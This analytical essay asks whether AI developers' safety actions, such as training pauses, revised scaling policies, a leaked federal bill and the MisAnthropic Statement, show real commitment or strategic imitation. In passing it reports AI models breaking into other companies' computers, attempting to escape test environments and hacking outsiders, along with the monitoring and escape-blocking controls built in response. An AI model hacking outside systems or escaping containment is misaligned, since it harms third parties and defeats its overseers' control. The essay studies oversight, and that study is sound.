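Almost any opportunist would also have paused. A model that breaks into other companies' computers is a defective product, and continuing to train it in the same way could make the defect worse. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares, and more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development. Carrying on without a pause would have worried future investors and staff. Anthropic's pause seems to have been longer than OpenAI's, but the incidents were different, so the extra weeks are weak evidence of which company cares more about safety.

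The companies' changes may be more informative. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts by a model to escape its test environment, and it cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. In April, three months before it reported its incidents, it had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work. An opportunist would also want some of these measures, to keep out thieves.

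Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns that are predictable and verifiable. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely thought to work at OpenAI, hoped that next time companies would slow down before an accident. A pause without an accident would be better evidence of commitment, since the developer would have less damage to repair.

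### Moonshot, Google, Meta and xAI

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

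Two weeks later Moonshot published the model's weights, which makes this precaution unusual. Anyone can now check the 81% score, but outsiders can't test the version that scored 90.5%. Moonshot can't withdraw the published model, but it could put the missing material back into the next one. Users could also teach the published model some of that material. Still, leaving knowledge out, unlike training a model to refuse, is one of the few precautions that can keep working after the weights are public.

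An opportunist could well have done the same, since 9.5 points on one test is little to give up for a reputation for responsibility. The act would have been stronger evidence if Moonshot had accepted a score close to its previous model's.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry-wide body to test frontier models, and leaders of other AI companies endorsed the idea, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026). The proposal requires nothing of Google until such a body exists. In October 2026, Google initially limited its Gemini 4 Carbon model to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis. Software companies often begin with a limited preview, so this resembles Anthropic's handling of Mythos only if Google limited access for safety reasons.

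Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that, because of safety concerns, the company would be careful about which of its most advanced models it released openly. Keeping a model closed also lets a company charge for it, so an opportunist would have made the same choice. xAI accepted the Department of War's terms in its best-known test.

None of these three companies is known to have given up as much for safety as Anthropic did in its dispute with the government. This is weak evidence against them, because outsiders might not know if a company had quietly cancelled a dangerous project. Google in particular earns so much from its other products that it could afford sacrifices it never announced.

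### What did Anthropic delay on 30 November?

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced the kind of slowdown that Roon had asked for. The news reports disagreed about what Anthropic was delaying. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, described a delay in training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in general release. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, shows that both are right, because the essay covers several measures:

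| Measure | What it holds back | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of at least six weeks, from November to January | pretraining of the next generation, the first and largest stage of training | smaller-scale research and development |
| Pause in general release | new frontier models, until filters against misuse improve | sales of all existing models |
| Limit on internal use | full deployment of one frontier model inside the company, until it has had more tests | use of other models |
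| Waiting period of 14 days | use of a newly trained frontier model to improve later models | other uses of that model |

The waiting period is an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require one of 60 to 90 days. The reports don't make clear whether the pause in releases was still in force on 30 November. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier and did not withdraw them.

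Amodei wrote that Anthropic was delaying the release of its next model because it needed time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay could last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in recent months (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

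### What the delay cost

Amodei wrote that a six-week delay is "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic loses the full six weeks only if all its other work waits for the pretraining run, and Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that smaller-scale research would make up some of the delay, "but far from all".

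Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a much smaller effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the postponed training run and found that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day waiting period throughout the rapid phase of AI progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The waiting period, which made fewer headlines, may therefore slow Anthropic down more than the postponed training run does.

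By a rough calculation, this disagreement changes the estimate of lost sales by billions of dollars. Suppose Anthropic's annualised revenue would have doubled from $81 billion to $162 billion over the next year. If the delay pushes that whole revenue path back by six weeks, the company loses about $9 billion in sales over the year, compared with about $0.6 billion if the delay is two and a half days.

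Outsiders can't see when a training run was due to start. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead. METR evaluators who work at Anthropic's offices might also be able to find out.

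A third reader argued, in line with the reputation models, that Amodei would not announce a fake pause now, because it would throw away trust for a small gain. That reader would expect a betrayal only in the last few months before superintelligence. This argument is a good reason to believe that the delay is real, but not that the company is committed, because an opportunist with a long horizon would also keep its word.

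An opportunist would also have found the delay attractive for other reasons. Better security protects its own property. The announcement came 12 days after the coalition behind *The MisAnthropic Statement* called Anthropic unsafe, and 11 days after more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. The new Congress, which may be more eager to regulate AI, takes office in January.

Moving more than 100 people is probably harder to explain this way. They are only about 2% of Anthropic's employees, but they come from the teams that determine how good its next model will be. Customers can't see who works on what, so much of the reputational benefit comes from the announcement, and an opportunist could have announced a smaller number.

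### Why did the shares rise?

Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) reported that they closed up 15.9%. The company's market value grew by about $190 billion that day, to $1.42 trillion, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026, in Korean). If investors were rewarding the delay, it cost Anthropic's owners nothing. A co-founder with $20 billion in shares would have gained about $3 billion on paper.

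Several other things could have moved the price that day:

- The shares had already risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). They had fallen below the offering price that week, and bargain hunters were probably buying.
- Other AI shares rose too. Alphabet gained 7.35% after analysts praised its new Gemini model, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reports.
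- There were rumours that Anthropic's revenue in November had been better than expected.
- Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Investors may have bought the shares because the company's models looked more powerful.

On the previous trading day, Anthropic gained about 4.8 times as much as the Nasdaq index. If that ratio had held on 30 November, when the Nasdaq rose 1.45%, the market alone would account for about 7 percentage points of Anthropic's 15.9% rise, leaving about 9 for the delay, the revenue rumours and the encryption news together. One day's ratio is a very shaky basis for this estimate, and the delay on its own could easily have had no effect on the price, or even lowered it.

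What Anthropic expected when it announced the delay matters more for judging its type than what happened afterwards. If it expected investors to dislike the delay, it was accepting a cost, but if it expected them to be pleased, an opportunist would have made the same announcement. An opportunist that expected the news to raise the share price would have done better to announce it before selling shares on 19 November, since it could then have charged more for them. The timing is therefore slight evidence that Anthropic did not expect a reward, though Amodei wrote only that the company had "recently" decided on the delay, which leaves open whether it decided before the sale.

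The next developer to announce a delay will know what happened to Anthropic's shares. Whatever moved them, its executives will find it easier to believe that investors like caution, so outsiders should treat a second delay as weaker evidence of a commitment to safety than the first.

### Can any good deed be explained away?

Amodei told Calvin that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each of Anthropic's nine decisions. He is right, as the cases above show, but a decision is worthless as evidence only if an opportunist would have had a strong enough motive to make the same decision. The table gives a rough judgement of how many opportunists would have done so in each case. It assumes that a committed developer would always have acted as described, and that the developer's reputation starts at 50% in each case.

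| Action | Opportunists who would have done the same | Reputation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the Department of War's terms | 30% | 77% |
| Strict biology filters | 50% | 67% |
| Withholding Mythos for four months | 60% | 63% |
| Barring Chinese-controlled customers | 70% | 59% |
| Delaying pretraining in November 2026 | 80% | 56% |
| Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro | 80% | 56% |
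| Pausing training after the summer incidents | 90% | 53% |

The percentages in the middle column are guesses, and readers can substitute their own. Combining them is harder because the actions may not be independent tests. If Anthropic's six actions were independent, together they would raise its reputation from 50% to about 96%. But if every opportunist that would refuse the Department of War's terms would also do the other five, all six actions would provide no more evidence than that refusal alone, and the reputation would rise only to 77%.

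Amodei argued that Anthropic's costly decisions "far outweigh" the lapses on Calvin's list. That compares the two lists by importance and cost, but they are evidence of the company's type only if an opportunist would have acted differently.

Calvin's first four items are neutral by this standard. They are Anthropic's in-house chip team, its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its use of Claude to lead 26% of its AI development tasks, and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei called them ordinary business that predated the call to slow down. Any developer that thinks it must stay at the frontier would do these things, whatever its motives.

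The next two items concern Anthropic's safety policies, including changes to its scaling policy. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better. One was a letter to Congress, later withdrawn in part. It attributed incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders to "misconfiguration" and played down the idea that the model had bad goals. Another was the remark that "you can't do safety from second place", made after the White House announced an accord on superintelligence. The third was the leaked bill, which would have overridden parts of state law.

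Amodei's defence, in Mowshowitz's summary, is that the right number of mistakes is not zero, which is reasonable for a company with thousands of employees. But honest mistakes should sometimes go against the company's interests, and all three of these went in its favour. They played down an embarrassing incident, justified staying in the lead, and could have weakened regulation. A critic would naturally pick mistakes like these, just as Amodei picked sacrifices, so neither list is a fair sample.

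If a committed developer has a 25% chance of sending such a letter in a given year and an opportunist has a 50% chance, the letter would halve the odds that the developer is committed and lower a reputation of 77% to about 63%. One fairly ordinary lapse can therefore undo much of the reputation gained from a very expensive refusal.

Mowshowitz thinks that none of Amodei's nine decisions was a scheme and that Anthropic made real sacrifices, but that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them invisible to the public, forced the decision. This is probably the most useful criticism, because it can hold even if the company acted in good faith. If a company had no real alternative, we learn little about what it would do if it had one, even when it made the decision for a good reason.

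When Anthropic called in June 2026 for a way to slow AI development worldwide, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the call was not genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Anthropic said at the time that a pause by one company alone would mostly hand the lead to others. A committed developer could believe this, particularly if it trusted its rivals less than itself. But an opportunist would also call for everyone to slow down while declining to stop alone, so the position doesn't show which kind of developer Anthropic is.

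### The race to the top

Amodei's reply to Calvin rested on a theory about why a safety-minded company should build frontier AI at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes the strategy as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". The idea is that a company shows careful development is commercially possible, and its rivals copy its practices to keep up in the competition for staff, customers and good press. Amodei calls this a race to the top and argues that it works best when the company setting the example is in the lead.

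The theory makes Anthropic's conduct hard to interpret. Staying at the frontier requires chips, money and fast research, which an opportunist also wants. If the theory is right, a committed developer and an opportunist would look alike for most of the race and differ only when leading conflicts with being careful.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead encourages others to race towards superintelligence too, which is a bad tradeoff if even the most careful company's practices are inadequate. Mowshowitz also worries that job candidates praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits want.

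Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. That weakens the case for staying in front no matter what, and it is hard to reconcile with the remark about second place that Calvin had criticised. How much influence a company loses by falling behind is an empirical question. If the loss is small, a committed developer could accept delays much longer than six weeks.

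The race to the top also works by getting rivals to copy safety practices. OpenAI, for example, promised almost at once to match Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators. Once all the rivals have adopted a practice, the public is safer, but the practice no longer distinguishes the company that started it. A committed developer that wants to be recognised as such therefore has to keep finding precautions that its rivals are not yet willing to copy.

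## What does a weakened safety promise reveal?

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful AI models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, so the promise at first looked like a success for the race to the top. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise, saying that one company could not sensibly hold back alone. Some critics took this as evidence that Anthropic had only been imitating a safety-committed developer.

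A committed developer may also have weakened the promise because it decided that the promise no longer made anyone safer. Or the company's preferences may have changed, so that it meant the promise in 2023 but would not mean it now. Patell and Guest call this change the type-shift problem.

### Is a revision a breach?

In the trust game, a developer commits a breach when it acts unsafely towards an audience that has trusted it, and a single breach reveals that it is an opportunist. The game doesn't include promises, so it doesn't directly cover a developer that rewrites its promise before doing anything unsafe. Announcing the revision at least lets the audience withdraw its trust before the developer acts unsafely.

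An opportunist may still prefer to announce a weaker promise. In the earlier example, a promise that carried a loss of 20 for breaking it deterred any breach with a stake below 30. If the developer can first rewrite the promise, losing only 5 in goodwill, and its customers still trust it, the promise deters only breaches with a stake below 15.

A committed developer is defined by taking the safe action, so it too may rewrite a promise that no longer describes that action. A revision is therefore weaker evidence of opportunism than a breach. Suppose a committed developer has a 20% chance of dropping an expensive promise in a given year and an opportunist has a 60% chance. Dropping the promise lowers a reputation of 50% to 25%, while a proven breach would lower it to zero. These percentages are invented, and the right ones depend on the developer's reasons and on when it acted.

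### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original wording required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its safety procedures.

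In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Of the recommendations it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one.
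- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither situation covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. If five competitors each have an independent 80% chance of making a convincing case, the chance that all five do so is 33%.

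Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced the new version. Tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had become dangerous, especially in biology, which made it hard to persuade governments and rivals to act. American politics had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that found protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

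Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In remarks to TIME quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive questioned whether it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

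In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It will publish a risk report every three to six months and grade its own progress towards public safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the chief executive's approval is no longer enough, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, must also approve the risk report.

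More disclosure can make up for a weaker promise. Suppose the penalty for being caught breaking the old promise was 20, but outsiders had only a 25% chance of noticing. Anthropic's expected penalty was then 5. If the penalty under the new promise is 10 but outsiders have a 60% chance of noticing, the expected penalty is 6. Nobody knows the real figures, but the comparison explains why a committed developer could have made this trade.

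Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that admitting a commitment won't hold is more honest than keeping it on paper, but they warn that rivals may use Anthropic's decision as an excuse. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the policy with pushing rivals to write their own frameworks but thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, gives the clearest statement of the imitation reading. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf says the company is dropping the "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Part of this complaint predates the revision, since Khlaaf thinks Anthropic always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to everyday harms such as chatbot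 errors and fraud. A company could have that fault and still be sincere about preventing catastrophes.

The timing is harder for Anthropic to explain. Mowshowitz notes that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections for more dangerous models. Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research pointed out at the time that the new version no longer required protection against some employees stealing the model weights.

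The February 2026 revision also came shortly before the old promise might have become hard to keep. One danger sign in the policy is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By August, Anthropic's private central estimate was that AI was making its research just under twice as fast.

An opportunist that saw this coming would have rewritten the promise in advance, but so would a committed developer that expected that it couldn't keep the promise and didn't want to break its word. The early date is therefore evidence of foresight but not much evidence of motive. Lowering a security standard a week before having to meet it is more suspicious, because the main thing that had changed was how soon the company needed to comply.

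Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy in April and May 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. That makes five versions in less than five months, after four in the previous two and a half years. Many of these changes may be improvements. But a promise that its maker can rewrite every month or so binds the maker only until the next version, even though Anthropic's board must approve each change and the company publishes a log of them.

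### Two promises by OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to 20%, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

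If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI broke this promise rather than revising it, and did not announce the breach. The multitask model predicts this kind of breach, because recruits could read the pledge but only insiders could see who got the chips.

Keeping the pledge should have become easier with time, because it promised a share of only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total had tripled every year, the pledged amount would have been less than 7% of that total after one year and about 2% after two. It is therefore hard to argue that circumstances made the pledge too hard to keep, though chips were scarce in the first year, when the team needed them.

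A change of preferences fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. Sutskever, the pledge's strongest supporter, sat on OpenAI's board when the company made the pledge. He lost his seat within five months, after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and Altman returned within days. But Altman ran the company both when it made the pledge and when the team reportedly went without chips. The pledge also served as a recruiting advertisement, which would have been useful to an opportunist that never intended to provide the chips.

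OpenAI's second promise concerns safeguards. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, publicly announced the adjustment, checked that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

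OpenAI announced the clause before using it, so the audience learned in advance when the promise might weaken. But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. And if every developer makes a conditional promise and relaxes its safeguards once a rival does, the least careful company can lower the whole industry's standards by lowering its own.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress had introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices, and both would override state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security, on models that escape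 containment and on automated AI research. Three other differences made it controversial:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or set standards. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking would do, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
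- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, pointed to another provision, which would allow a model to be blocked only if it threatened more than 50 lives.

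Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered these criticisms, and Mowshowitz (2026) replied point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had asked what the company's public proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said the threshold came straight from Californian law, and argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because a government could abuse the power to halt a model. He promised changes to the language on state law and said it was probably time to re-evaluate the threshold.

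Mowshowitz answered that a company that circulates a bill is asking for that bill, whatever else it might want. Mowshowitz also thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI accidents could be irreversible. The government can already do this in practice, as it showed in June when it restricted Anthropic's own models.

The difference between what Anthropic proposed in public and what it circulated in private is better evidence than either text alone. In June the company had publicly proposed letting the government block dangerous models. An opportunist would ask for strong rules in public, where voters and recruits could hear, and weak ones in private. Anthropic also holds its own reviewers to a higher standard than the private draft would have set for the industry. Under its scaling policy, a reviewer needs significant experience,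 may hold no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend on its goodwill for revenue. Anthropic can relax that standard whenever its board agrees, which it couldn't do with a law.

Self-protection is another motive, and it has nothing to do with imitation. Hashim thinks the draft is clearly the work of a company that wanted to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. By October federal agencies had blacklisted Anthropic and cut foreign nationals off from its models. A committed developer could sincerely fear giving the same officials more power and still write a bad bill.

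In the exchange with Calvin, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. That concession was easy to make, since Cimino had already promised to revise the draft. A revised bill that gave regulators real power would be more informative, particularly if Anthropic kept supporting it after public attention moved on.

| Promise or position | What happened to it | How outsiders learned |
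|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind (2023) | it now applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its rivals are careful | Anthropic announced it and gave reasons |
| OpenAI will give a safety team 20% of its computing power (2023) | the team reportedly never received it | resignations and anonymous sources |
| OpenAI will keep set safeguards on dangerous models (2023) | it may adjust them if a rival has weaker ones | OpenAI announced it |
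| Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous models (2026) | its private draft made blocking difficult | a leak |

The announced changes give the audience time to react, and a developer that only wanted to deceive would have had less reason to announce them. The other two are more worrying, because without leaks and resignations the public would still believe the original version.

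### Scoring companies on their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight commitments made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onward. It broke each commitment into a detailed checklist and gave credit only for conduct the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

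The companies did worst on securing their model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. A company with good security could still score zero if it published nothing about it. But the results match what the multitask model predicts about an opportunist. An imitator that published a great deal would score well on this test. OpenAI's first place has no bearing on its 20% pledge, which was not one of the eight commitments.

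The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes a broader assessment, the AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, using public information and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D on preparing for the existential risks of AI more capable than people. The grades measure safety practices more than whether companies kept their promises, and they depend on the experts' judgement.

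Scores like these can rank companies, but they give little indication of how a company would behave if a promise became very burdensome to keep. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* suggests that it may be more useful to ask how to assess a developer's trustworthiness without relying on explicit commitments. Every developer would like the benefits of a commitment without the burden of keeping it, and outsiders may struggle to judge whether a developer has kept one.

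### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It calls on people to oppose Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", which it says the company justifies as serving the greater good.

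The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on contracts. They disagree widely about AI. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, a founder of a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

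A signature is evidence about Anthropic only if the signer would not have signed a similar statement about a more careful company. The leaders of PauseAI, who campaign to stop frontier development altogether, would probably call any frontier developer unsafe. Some signatories compete with Anthropic, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs River AI. Dan Hendrycks, who heads CAIS, has advised xAI on safety. The charges may still be true, but the number of signatures is weaker evidence for them than it seems.

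Some of the charges are stronger than others. Anthropic did weaken its pledge, but "quietly" doesn't describe the February revision, which it announced with a long explanation. The word fits the leaked bill much better. Anthropic also does warn about self-improving AI while racing to build it, but a company would do the same if it honestly believed that someone worse would otherwise build it first.

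The Statement seems ambiguous on this point. "Safety branding" suggests imitation, but Hendrycks told reporters that the danger was "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". A company that has convinced itself of this is not pretending. It may be just as dangerous, but exposing its motives won't change its conduct, because it doesn't believe it has anything to hide.

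On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei spoke of the company's obsession with safety. Anthropic had given a fuller answer to a similar accusation in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. Anthropic also pointed to its scaling policy, although seven months earlier it had narrowed that policy's promise to pause.

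A company can be both "strongest in the industry" and "not a safe AI company." The Future of Life Institute's index ranked Anthropic first, and the institute's founder and president both signed the Statement. These positions are consistent because the top grade in the index was a C+.

### When the preferences change

Patell and Guest wrote about states, but their reasons for expecting type shifts also apply to companies. Leaders are replaced, or come to want different things. A shift towards aggression may also become more likely as dominance comes within reach, since people don't know how they will behave with that much power until they have it.

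Even a small yearly chance that a committed developer becomes opportunistic adds up. In the earlier example, an audience that would lose 50 if betrayed and 5 if it refused to trust should stop trusting once the chance of a shift exceeds 10%. If the chance is 3% each year, it reaches 8.7% after three years and 11.5% after four. The audience could then rightly trust the developer with a power it will gain in three years but not with one it will gain in four. If the chance rose to 15% in the year when dominance came into view, the risk in that year alone would exceed the 10% threshold.

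Old evidence also becomes less informative. If a committed developer has a 3% chance each year of losing its commitment, an audience that was certain of that commitment in 2023 should be only 86% certain of it in 2028 if it learns nothing more. A founder's sacrifices are therefore weaker evidence as the founder's influence declines.

Type shifts can help a reputation last. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, who proved that reputations fade when conduct is hard to observe, suggested that lasting reputations may exist because types can change. If the audience always has some doubt about the developer's type, it keeps watching, and the developer still has a reason to prove itself.

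### More than two types

A company's preferences can shift without anybody changing their mind. Suppose three executives decide by majority vote whether to accept a military surveillance contract and whether to race to build more powerful AI. Ana opposes both. Ben opposes the contract but believes that racing is the safe course. Carla favors both. The company refuses the contract and races, each by two votes to one, so it looks committed on one question and opportunistic on the other. If Ana resigns and someone like Carla replaces her, the company accepts the contract too.

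Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 was mixed in a similar way. On 24 February it gave up its promise to pause. Three days later the government began cutting it off for refusing to allow surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is hard to explain both decisions by a single hidden trait.

The example also shows that resignations both inform outsiders, as Coxon's did, and change who is left to vote. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Coxon resigned out of concern that AI could cause human extinction. If everyone with that concern left, departures alone could turn a committed company into an opportunistic one.

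A deeper problem with the two-type model is that it assumes the developer and its audience agree on which action is safe, when the argument about pausing is a disagreement about that. Suppose a catastrophe is 4% likely if a careful developer leads the race and 10% likely if its rival leads. If the careful developer pauses, the rival leads and the risk is 10%. If it keeps going, it has an even chance of leading, so the risk is 7% plus whatever the extra competition adds. Racing is then safer as long as the extra competition adds less than 3 percentage points.

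This argument is sensitive to the developer's opinion of its rival. If the rival's true figure is 6%, pausing gives a risk of 6% and racing gives 5% plus the effect of competition. The margin shrinks to 1 point, so racing is safer only if competition adds less than that. A developer can get this wrong in good faith by thinking a little too well of itself, as Hendrycks accuses Anthropic of doing.

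We can add such a sincere racer to the model. Suppose a strictly committed developer has a 10% chance of dropping a promise to pause, a sincere racer 90% and an opportunist 70%. Suppose also that the first two would certainly refuse the Department of War's terms, while an opportunist has a 30% chance of refusing. These figures are guesses, like those in the earlier examples.

| | Strictly committed | Sincere racer | Opportunist |
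|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| After it drops the promise to pause | 8% | 52% | 40% |
| After it also refuses the Department's terms | 11% | 72% | 17% |

An audience that considers only two types of developer has to treat one of Anthropic's decisions as a fluke. With three types, the two decisions together suggest that Anthropic is a sincere racer. That is better news for the Pentagon's critics than for people who want a pause, because a sincere racer will refuse a harmful contract but keep racing.

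### Telling the readings apart

Several observations would favour one explanation over the others.

| Observation | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Internal messages from 2023 in which executives say they never expected to pause | imitation from the start |
| Another requirement relaxed just before the company has to meet it, with no new reason | imitation |
| A private proposal that is again weaker than the public one | imitation |
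| The old promise restored once rivals accept the same rule | a committed developer or a sincere racer |
| A long pause while a careless rival catches up | strict commitment |
| Plans from 2023 that set aside money for a pause, abandoned after a change of leaders or owners | changed preferences |
| Long-serving staff who say that the company used to decide such questions differently | changed preferences |

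Some of this evidence already exists but is not public. The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas could reveal internal messages, and embedded evaluators may hear how staff discuss a requirement before the company relaxes it. Evidence of changed preferences will be the hardest to interpret. Staff who leave a company often think it used to be better, and Anthropic's owners changed only when it listed on 19 November 2026, so the effects may take years to appear.

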